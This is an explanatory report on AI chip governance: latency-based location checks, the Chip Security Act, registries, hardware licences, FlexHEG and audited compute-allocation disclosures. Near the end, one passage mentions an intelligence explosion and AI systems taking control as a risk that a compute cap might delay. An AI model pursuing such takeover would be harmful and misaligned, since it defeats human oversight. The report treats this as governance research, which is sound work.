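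The most thorough comparison of tracking methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise said in an interview with Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*) that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. Inventory software, video, mail-in inspections, satellite positioning and network-based methods fell short on security.

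### How a timed signal limits the distance

The check starts when a trusted server in a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock. The challenge is a random number the server has not used before. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns the result. The server stops the clock and verifies the signature.

The holder cannot prepare a reply in advance because the number is new each time. The signature shows which chip replied. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

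Suppose the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds. The signal has gone there and back, so it spent at most 1 millisecond travelling each way. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, and a signal in optical fibre about 200, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong:

At the speed of light: 2 ÷ 2 × 300 = 300 kilometres

At its speed in fibre: 2 ÷ 2 × 200 = 200 kilometres

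For an ordinary internet connection, even the lower figure is probably too high, since cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. But a regulator who wants certainty has to use 300 kilometres, because the holder might be using a radio link, which is faster than fibre.

The holder can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer while the key stays inside the chip. Congested networks and slow equipment also only delay the reply, so these ordinary errors cause false alarms about honest owners but don't let a chip in China pass the check.

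One server can only narrow the chip's location to a circle. If other servers also get a quick reply, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. The table shows the remaining area if the servers are 300 kilometres apart, at the corners of a triangle, and each receives a reply after 2 milliseconds.

| Servers | Possible area at the speed of light | Possible area at the speed in fibre |
|---|---|---|
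| One | 283,000 km² | 126,000 km² |
| Two | 111,000 km² | 18,000 km² |
| Three | 63,000 km² | 3,300 km² |

Even with the third server, the chip could be anywhere in an area about the size of Latvia if the regulator allows for signals travelling at the speed of light. The areas in the fibre column are much smaller, but a holder with a link faster than fibre could have the chip outside them.

Export enforcement usually needs much less precision, because the question is whether the chip is in a forbidden country. The Malaysian state of Johor, for example, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost province. A signal needs at least this long to get there and back:

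2 × 1,900 ÷ 300 = 12.7 milliseconds

If a server in Johor receives a signed reply in less time than a signal needs to travel to Hainan and back, the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in a nearby data centre should easily reply in time. The test is harder to pass near a border, where the position of the servers matters more than their number. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could confirm that a chip is outside China only if the reply came back in under a millisecond. A chip 200 kilometres south of the city could never reply to that server so quickly.

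### Accuracy and cost

Researchers have tested delay measurements on the internet for years, mostly to locate ordinary computers. The undated paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites 2022 work by Kohls and colleagues with a median error of under 100 kilometres. Half the errors were larger than that, so the figure better supports using the method to identify a country than a city. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but only if the chip's holder does not interfere with it.

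In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne preferred delay measurements to the alternatives and estimated the cost at under $1 million, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. CSET was less optimistic in a more recent assessment, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The servers probably cost less than maintaining the software, keeping the records up to date and investigating chips that fail the test.

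The CSET researchers compared timed signals with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would find for its cost. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar in any scenario. That consistency makes the result hard to dismiss, although all the scenarios come from one model and share its assumptions. The model also counts detections, and the two methods detect different things. An inspector can establish that a rack is empty, while a failed signal only gives BIS a reason to send an inspector. CSET therefore recommends using timed signals for routine checks and sending inspectors to follow up leads.

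The basic technique already works on AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, and cites Erich Grunewald, co-author of the 2025 smuggling estimate, as saying that the technique relies on the attestation function of modern GPUs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own chips across its data centres, according to two people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is limited evidence that the technique would work for a regulator, because Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, while a regulator has to deal with owners who may want the check to fail.

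### Chips that do not answer

A chip cannot reply to a location check if it has no power, or if it is in a warehouse, a broken server or a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. A smuggler can also prevent a reply by disconnecting the chip, so a missing reply does not show which of these has happened.

How much this matters depends on how often honest owners' chips fail to reply. Suppose 100,000 chips are due to reply in a month. If 3% fail to reply for innocent reasons and smugglers have taken another 500 to China, BIS has 3,500 missing replies to explain, and only one in seven is from a smuggled chip. Patterns would help, because 500 chips from one buyer that stop replying in the same week look different from 500 scattered failures. BIS would still need inspectors to confirm what happened. It could also require owners to explain why a chip has not replied for a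 long time, which would shift the work to them.

Physical access is a more serious problem because the method assumes that only the chip can produce its signature. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone who holds the chip may be able to extract its key. Another device near the server could then sign in the chip's place, making a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia. Ansari graded attestation as still requiring research in this case.

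Tee and Happel propose to identify each chip by its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences between chips of the same model, instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A regulator would have to distinguish among hundreds of thousands of chips, so the idea is promising but some way from use.

But extracting keys chip by chip would take time and skill that smugglers don't need today. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody should expect enforcement to stop all smuggling, and that the aim is to find and break up large rings. He expects location checks to raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how much smuggling that would deter.

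Even a correct location may not show who controls or uses a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would also pass every location test. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a podcast on the November rule, estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. Location checks and customer checks therefore can't replace each other, because they cover different routes to compute.

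### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a House version followed six days later. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the first version would have required exporters to fit advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms", which could include export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and authentication software. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

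The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the central provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have one year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism for any covered chip exported or re-exported to a foreign country, or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern, but only as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect.

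The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and timed signals as the options. The Commerce Department chooses among them, so the same law could produce a strict system or a weak one. A company attestation has the same weaknesses as any other declaration. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that the bill's inspections are "periodic" and, unlike nuclear inspections, need not be unannounced. This is a good point, although the Commerce Department could still order surprise visits.

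The bill also requires chip makers to report credible information about diversion and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It does not require a kill switch for disabling chips remotely, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause that rules out that reading.

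Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* explains that the Senate added a companion version to its defence bill. Congressional leaders have since agreed to include the measure in the final text, which Congress had not published by 4 December 2026. Eastland's sources said the measure had changed little, and she describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final wording keeps that "or", companies may be able to comply by using only inventory software, which CSET does not consider secure enough. If the measure becomes law this month with its deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

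That timetable is tight but not unreasonable. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that could be in place within about a year. CSET recommends starting more gradually, by letting companies try methods of their choice before BIS decides whether to require one. The bill allows this, as long as the trial period doesn't become permanent.

### The industry's objection and Nvidia's private answer

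The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

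Foster wants the bill to pass, and he conceded that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, Newsroom America reports. Nvidia's conduct supports Foster's account, which would be weak evidence by itself. By December 2025, three months before the association's objection, the company had privately demonstrated a location feature, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

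"Untested" would therefore have been a fairer description than "infeasible" of what Nvidia could do, although the association also speaks for companies whose chips may lack the same functions. A demonstration with a cooperative customer does not show that the feature would withstand a chip holder trying to defeat it. The bill also demands only feasible techniques, which weakens the objection.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

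On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The announcement came three days before senators questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, while Congress was deciding whether to make tracking compulsory.

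Fleet Intelligence seems to have grown out of the feature that Nvidia demonstrated in 2025. At the time, Nvidia described a program that customers install themselves and that uses telemetry, the chip's measurements of its own operation, "to monitor fleet health, integrity and inventory". TRT World reports that, according to an Nvidia official, the program would estimate a chip's location from the communication delay to servers run by Nvidia. The first version was for Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was exploring support for the two older generations, which include the H100 and A100 chips involved in several of the smuggling cases. Customers could choose whether to use the program at that stage.

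Eastland does not report how many chips the new requirement covers, when customers must comply, how accurate the location data is, what happens when a chip stops reporting, or who can see the data outside an audit. As she describes it, the requirement applies only to neoclouds. It would not cover a manufacturer or university abroad that runs its own servers, or a shell company that buys chips and never installs the software. It would also miss chips that smugglers buy inside the United States, as in the Texas case.

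The requirement could still be useful. If every legitimate neocloud reports its chips, a customer that refuses or whose chips disappear stands out, and Nvidia can stop supplying it. But Nvidia would then be looking for violations by its own customers, and each violation it finds may cost it future sales. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid a conflict of interest. Nvidia's system, as the company described it in 2025, relies on servers that Nvidia runs.

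### Chip registries and Malaysia's disclosure duty

Knowing where a chip is helps only if one also knows where it should be. On its way from the designer to the final user, a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each may record only its own sale. Proposed chip registries would combine those records. An entry might list the chip's serial number, owner and approved site, and each new owner would have to update it.

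The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that exporters and owners notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. It argued that BIS could require this under its existing powers. IAPS pairs location checks with a central registry. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several sales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

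A chip registry is technically simple, since a list of a few million chips is a small database. Keeping it accurate is harder. Honest owners have to report resales, repairs and scrapped chips, or the registry will fill with errors that look like smuggling. Someone also has to check the entries, since owners can lie in a registry as easily as in any other declaration. Registries and timed signals work better together, because the registry gives a chip's expected location and the signal tests whether the chip is there.

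Malaysia is approaching the problem from the importing side. In November 2026 it announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The records could be valuable because Malaysia was the world's fourth-largest importer of AI chips, according to Chris McGuire in ChinaTalk. The two disclosures can also be roughly checked against each other. Based on the earlier figures for a large cluster, 10,000 H100s would draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If a data centre declares that many chips but uses three megawatts, most of them are idle, in storage or somewhere else.

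Malaysia's reporting duty still relies on declarations, and import figures do not show whether a chip later left the country. Its value to American investigators depends on whether Malaysia shares the data and whether Malaysian officials visit the sites. It has a political advantage over an American tracking system because Malaysia collects the information about its own data centres.

### Exposed sites, costs and untracked chips

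Tech Policy Press objected in May 2025 that tracking could expose sensitive sites, and R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the bill would give attackers new openings. It also argues that putting the measure in the defence bill has prevented a proper debate. This criticism is fair, because the final text of the security requirement was still unpublished days before the expected vote.

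How much a system exposes depends on its design. A timed signal that places a chip within 300 kilometres reveals little about a building already visible to neighbours and in satellite images. A registry that lists the exact address, owner and number of chips reveals much more. Telemetry could too, since figures on how hard the chips are working might show a competitor when a developer is training a new model. The regulator needs only a small part of this information, so a server could report that a chip has passed the test for its approved country without sharing the measurements.

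Sites without an internet connection need another way to verify where their chips are, because connecting them for a location check would defeat the purpose of isolating them. CAIS Action Fund replies that their owners could use on-site audits instead, and stresses that under the bill companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. Audits would solve the problem only if the Commerce Department keeps them as an option, and these owners would face higher costs than most.

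Checking a chip's location probably costs little compared with the price of the chip, but the burden falls mainly on firms that comply. A large cloud company can add a location check to the software it already uses to manage its machines. A smaller buyer may have to install and maintain a separate program, report every faulty server and wait for permission to move equipment. A false alarm that delayed the buyer's next order could cost more than the system itself.

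Tracking would also lead smugglers to pay more for older chips that cannot report their location, and these chips would remain in circulation for years. The March text partly addresses this because it also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, so the duty could apply when someone resells an old chip. It would not apply while a chip stays with its current owner.

Lawful buyers who distrust American tracking could turn to Chinese suppliers, and Beijing has encouraged that distrust by questioning Nvidia about possible back doors. For now, buyers who switched would get weaker chips and might not get any, because Huawei cannot make enough even for China. Switching will become more attractive if Chinese production catches up. Buyers would have less reason to switch if the tracking system reported only which country a chip is in than if it sent Nvidia detailed data about their work.

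## Chips that limit or license their own use

A location check can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but it cannot stop it from working there. Some researchers want to build the rules into the hardware, so that a chip slows down, stops or cannot join a large cluster unless its owner complies.

Much of the technology already exists, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Security hardware in an iPhone keeps the owner from installing unauthorised apps, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But manufacturers seldom design such features to withstand a well-funded owner who wants to remove the restriction.

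### A licence that runs out

CNAS proposed that data-centre chips work only with an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The licensor could refuse to renew it if, for example, the owner had bought the chip in breach of export controls.

James Petrie describes one such design in detail in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). The manufacturer stores the licensor's public key in the chip's permanent memory, where the owner cannot change it. To renew the licence, the chip generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensor. The licensor signs a licence that contains this number and an allowance of computation. The chip verifies the signature and adds the allowance to its balance. Computing uses up the balance, and the chip stops when the balance reaches zero. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because the number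 is new each time.

An allowance of 2,160 chip-hours, for instance, would last 90 days if the chip ran constantly and 180 days if it ran half the time. A smaller allowance would let the licensor cut off a smuggler sooner but give honest owners less time to fix a failed renewal.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner could block a command to switch off, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. If the chip instead needs a licence to keep running, blocking messages only makes it stop sooner, because it can't receive a renewal.

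RAND, an American research institute, has a similar scheme called offline licensing. As Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its full performance. An H100 would go from 15,832 TPP to 158, so it would take 100 unlicensed chips to do the work of one licensed chip. He compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that requires a licence to use some of a processor's features.

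The quickest way to introduce licences is through firmware, the basic software that starts and controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support them within a year. But an attacker may need to defeat only one component. Petrie's later design therefore spreads the check across thousands of small circuits, each of which controls something the chip needs. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the H100's share would be:

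10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once engineers add protection against physical attacks. Even three times as many would be only 1.5% of the chip's transistors, so securing the circuits is probably harder than fitting them on the chip.

### Limits on linking chips

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a regulator could also limit how many chips can work together. RAND's "fixed set" would let a chip communicate at full speed only with other chips on an authorised list. BIS has asked for comments on a similar idea, which would restrict communication outside the authorised group to less than one gigabyte a second, compared with the 900 gigabytes a second an H100 can exchange.

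Suppose a set contained 256 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours, so the set would need:

94,000,000 ÷ 256 ÷ 8,760 hours a year = 42 years

The owner could still run models, fine-tune them and train small ones. A fixed set also needs no renewal, so nobody could switch off a foreign data centre by withholding it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that control over connections could help protect model weights and training data from theft, which gives data centre owners a reason to want it.

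New training methods could make the limit obsolete because they need much less communication between chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports hardware controls in general, calls the long-term value of networking limits "increasingly questionable". It cites research suggesting that large training runs can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Ansari also found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

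The limit would do little to restrict inference, because an owner with 1,000 separate sets could run copies of the same model on all of them. An exporter worried only about training may accept that, but not one worried about how much AI a rival can use.

### FlexHEG: a second processor that checks the rules

Licences and fixed sets each enforce one kind of rule. The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) would enforce many kinds, and its operators could change the rules without replacing the hardware. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned three reports on the design, all dated April 2025.

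Petrie and colleagues would seal an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record what the chip computed and sign statements about it. To measure a training run, the guarantee processors would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, and processors further along would add the receipts up. If three groups of chips contributed to a model, the sum might be:

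(2 + 3 + 4) × 10^24 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The regulator would receive only a signed statement that the total was below the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The exact figure, the data and the model would stay with the developer. The regulator would no longer have to rely on the developer's own total.

The guarantee processor could also block any operation that would take the total above a set limit. The owner would have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working. If someone tried to open the enclosure, another circuit would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

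Such a system could check only what happens inside the enclosure. If a user searches a program for security flaws, the computation is the same whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them. Developers might also evade a limit by dividing a system into parts that each look small. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much routing everything through a second processor would slow the AI chip.

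FlexHEG doesn't have to start with a new chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also covers retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware or software. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and protect the server with locks, seals and cameras. It would be less secure but would show whether the system works in a real data centre.

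Researchers have built a prototype of one function on existing hardware, which tests a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. But Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured a FlexHEG or a chip with embedded off-switches, or tested either against physical attacks.

Most of the remaining work would fall to chip companies, which have little commercial reason to restrict their own products. CNAS suggested rewarding them with easier access to export markets. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed doing this under the AI Diffusion Rule by letting buyers in less trusted countries import up to 1,700 chips under simplified terms if the chips had a "High Security" certificate, and fewer if they did not. Petrie and colleagues also expected the rule's security requirements to create demand for FlexHEG-like technology. The Trump administration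 abandoned the rule a month after their report.

### Which of the twenty measures work today

On Ansari's scale, the 20 measures and their variants fall into these groups:

| Grade | Measures |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' usage records; recognising training when customers cooperate; rough estimates from power use; analysis of customs data; site inspections; refusing cloud customers; export controls on chips and chipmaking tools; reporting large training runs |
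| Near-term | Customer checks; recognising training that customers disguise; timed location signals; chip registries; attestation based on commercial products; limits on cluster size set outside the chip; full controls on chip production |
| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; attestation that can withstand a hostile state; private verification of whole jobs; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG; built-in off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
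| Speculative | Training that needs several parties' signatures; limits on linking built into the chip; political acceptance of remote disabling |

Almost all the measures in the top row work from outside the chip, through companies, inspectors or border controls. The measures that would make a chip limit its own use are all in the bottom two rows.

Ansari's grade for built-in limits on linking is surprisingly low, given that restricting links to a fixed set of chips seems simpler than building a FlexHEG. Ansari's reasons are that no such chip exists, that nobody knows where to set the limit, and that training methods may soon make it useless. The last two reasons are about whether the limit would be worth having, so the grade may understate how easily a manufacturer could build one.

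### Evidence of tampering instead of tamper-proof chips

Whether a protected chip is secure enough depends on who is attacking it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to save money or avoid reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which manufacturers can largely address with existing techniques. Well-funded criminal or political groups may also attack the hardware, but only on selected chips. A state with specialist laboratories can probably defeat the protections on almost any chip it takes apart.

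But taking chips apart one by one is slow, and a frontier training run needs thousands. Ansari therefore thinks designers should aim to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and to make cheating by states detectable. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count nuclear material and look for signs of interference. If a state in an agreement altered its own chips, inspectors could find broken seals, damaged parts or chips missing from the registry. He considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

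Tamper evidence is a realistic standard for an agreement that allows inspections, but it does not help much against smuggling. Broken seals on a chip in a secret Chinese data centre are useless as evidence if no inspector can get in. Export controls would need chips that resist attack for long enough to make smuggling unprofitable. CNAS recommends tamper-evident chips where occasional inspections are possible, with stronger protection in later generations.

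### How long it takes to replace the installed chips

A function built into new chips does nothing about those already in use. How quickly the new ones come to dominate depends on how fast the total grows. Suppose installed computing power doubles every year and every chip made from January 2029 has the function. If the total is 100 units at that point, it will be 400 after two years, and at least 300 of those will be new:

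300 ÷ 400 = 75%

After four years the total will be 1,600 units, of which at least 1,500 will be new:

1,500 ÷ 1,600 = 94%

The growth rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Yearly growth in installed compute | Share with the function after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 56% | 80% |
| 2 times | 75% | 94% |
| 3 times | 89% | 99% |

These shares would be higher if owners scrapped any old chips, and lower if some manufacturers stayed outside the scheme. If Chinese factories supplied a quarter of new computing power and left the function out, the share after four years of doubling would be 70%, not 94%.

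A high share can also mislead, because the original 100 units would still exist. Even the chips already smuggled into China, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days if they were in a single cluster.

CNAS estimated that leading companies would first need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough, and Ansari cites a further four years for the chips to become widespread. If the companies began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the concentration of chipmaking, which lets a few governments impose such a function, might last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. This leaves little room for delay, even if companies start work without a law requiring it.

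Firmware updates would be faster, but the owner of a chip already in use has to install them, and a smuggler would have no reason to.

### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no technical evidence that the H20 had any.

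Nvidia denied the allegation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He considered a phone's remote-wipe function different because the owner chooses to use it. He also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government was to hold copies of the keys, but the project failed after researchers found flaws and the public objected.

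Supporters of hardware controls reply that Reber's objection does not apply to every design. CNAS (2024) accepts that some mechanisms are undesirable, but cites Apple's Secure Enclave as one that protects the customer. In its earlier report, CNAS said licences require neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. The Chip Security Act avoids the dispute for now because it does not require a way to disable chips remotely.

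CNAS is right that a licence the buyer knows about is not a back door in the usual sense. But Reber's main point still holds, because a switch the buyer knows about can still fail or be used by someone who shouldn't have access to it. Knowing about the switch also does little to help a buyer whose machines stop during a diplomatic dispute.

Petrie and colleagues want to publish the whole FlexHEG design so that rival states can look for hidden functions. Because the manufacturer might build something other than the published design, they also propose that experts take sample chips apart to compare them with the plans, and that all parties monitor the factories. This could address China's suspicion of a secret function, but it would considerably reduce the manufacturer's own secrecy.

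A FlexHEG could also be built to verify claims without being able to block anything. The designers say this version would give states no new coercive power. It would still give them more reliable information, which they could use to decide whom to punish by other means, but a foreign buyer could at least be sure the machines would keep running.

### Who holds the keys

A chip that needs a licence to run gives power to whoever can issue one. If only the US government could issue licences, it could act quickly against smugglers, but it could also pressure any country that used American chips. Unlike export controls, which affect future purchases, licences affect machines a country already depends on. Washington reversed its policy on the H20 chip twice in 2025, so buyers would have good reason to fear sudden changes. Ansari notes that even the IAEA cannot disable a country's nuclear facilities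 remotely.

If the manufacturer kept the licensing keys, foreign buyers would depend on a dominant company as well as on its government. Buyers already trust Nvidia to some extent, because an H100 checks for the company's signature on its firmware whenever it starts. But Nvidia must obey American law, so Washington could order it to stop renewing licences. The company could also charge for renewals or treat favoured customers better.

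The alternative is to require signatures from several parties. How this distributes power depends on how many signatures a licence needs. With five states, for example:

| Signatures needed | States that can approve a licence together | States that must refuse in order to block it |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, a buyer is well protected against being cut off, but a single lenient state can undermine the rules. If all five must sign, any of them can stop everyone else's work. A majority rule is a compromise, though three close allies among the five could control the decisions together. Countries without a signature would still be dependent, though depending on the group may be better than depending on the United States alone.

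Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the design's most distinctive advantages in international governance. Shared keys would matter most there, but they are the least developed part of the design. Ansari found no prototype and no settled answer to who should sign, how signers should protect their keys or what should happen if a signer does not respond. Shared keys also could not hold a powerful state to an agreement forever, because a country that makes its own chips could start producing unrestricted ones.

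Designers can limit the effect of refusing a licence, whoever holds the keys. Petrie and colleagues propose a set of permissions that no licensor can withdraw, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a licence might still work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities have already approved as safe. A hospital could keep using its diagnostic software during a dispute between governments, while a developer could not start a large training run. But under the same guarantee, the authorities could not reliably force owners to stop running an approved model that later turned out to be dangerous.

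## Audited reports of how AI companies use their chips

Chips that enforce rules on their owners would take years to build and deploy widely. But AI companies already know much about what their chips are doing, because they have to schedule and pay for the work. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, suggested that companies publish a summary of this information and let outsiders check it. The group calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures.

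Parts of the idea appeared in *Improving verifiability in AI development*, a 2020 report that OpenAI published with outside researchers. It recommended third-party audits and called for at least one AI company to measure in great detail the computing power used for a single project. The new proposal covers all of a company's computing, including inference and most failed experiments, which compute thresholds leave out.

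Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs audited reports of chip use. If a government delayed large training runs, for example, a company could keep training on unmonitored chips. He also warns that researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay. Developers could then make a sudden leap when training resumed, or a rival could steal the unused improvements. Limiting research compute would also slow progress on algorithms. Lifland has "medium" confidence in these arguments.

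### What a company would record and publish

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the reporting system. A company would keep a database of every job its chips do, recording how many chip-hours each job used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the entry would also identify the code, the datasets, and any AI agent that started the job. One example entry is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

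For inference, the company would record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output was later used in training. It would also keep the conversation, unless the customer's contract barred it from storing data.

A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so the company would convert its chip use into a common unit, such as H100-hours. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by purpose. "Capabilities research" covers any work that makes AI more capable, including work that also makes it safer. It includes experimenting with new algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these tasks. The other categories are research with little effect on capabilities, serving customers, and running classifiers to detect misuse. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

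It might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen would first include the reports in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel where a false statement carries a serious penalty.

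### One disclosure in numbers

The proposal includes an invented company's disclosure before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
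| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 2% counts towards capabilities because the company learns from those conversations. The company's capabilities share is therefore 66% before the change and 20% after it.

Percentages hide how much computing this is. Suppose the company has chips equivalent to one million H100s. In two weeks, they provide:

1,000,000 × 14 × 24 = 336 million chip-hours

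At 66%, capabilities research gets 222 million of them. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million, so the company could complete one in six days if it did no other capabilities work. At 20%, it would need about 20 days, and at 15%, about 26. A cap on the share slows all capabilities research, but it does not prevent the company from training any particular model.

### A 15% cap and a year's delay

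Larsen and Dean's blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. This is a period of very rapid progress that might begin once AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, so governments should use it to prepare something more lasting.

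The estimate assumes that such an explosion is coming and that extra compute would bring it closer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but consider it less clear how much this will accelerate progress. A cap would also have to bind every leading developer, and companies would have to report honestly or be caught if they didn't. January 2027 is an optimistic start date, since no company is known to have adopted the reports.

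Even if all this holds, the delay depends heavily on how much progress slows when researchers have fewer chips. The table estimates the delay to progress that would take 12 months at the example company's original 66%, under three assumptions about how the speed of progress depends on research compute. The calculation is simple and much cruder than a forecast.

| Speed of progress rises in proportion to | Delay with a 15% cap | Delay with a 20% cap |
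|---|---|---|
| Compute | 41 months | 28 months |
| The square root of compute | 13 months | 10 months |
| Compute to the power of 0.3 | 7 months | 5 months |

The middle figure for the 15% cap, for instance, comes from:

12 × (√(66 ÷ 15) − 1) = 13 months

This is close to the paper's estimate but does not confirm it, because the 12 months and the square root are both arbitrary. The delay also depends on the starting share. For a company that now devotes 40% to capabilities research, the same formula gives under eight months.

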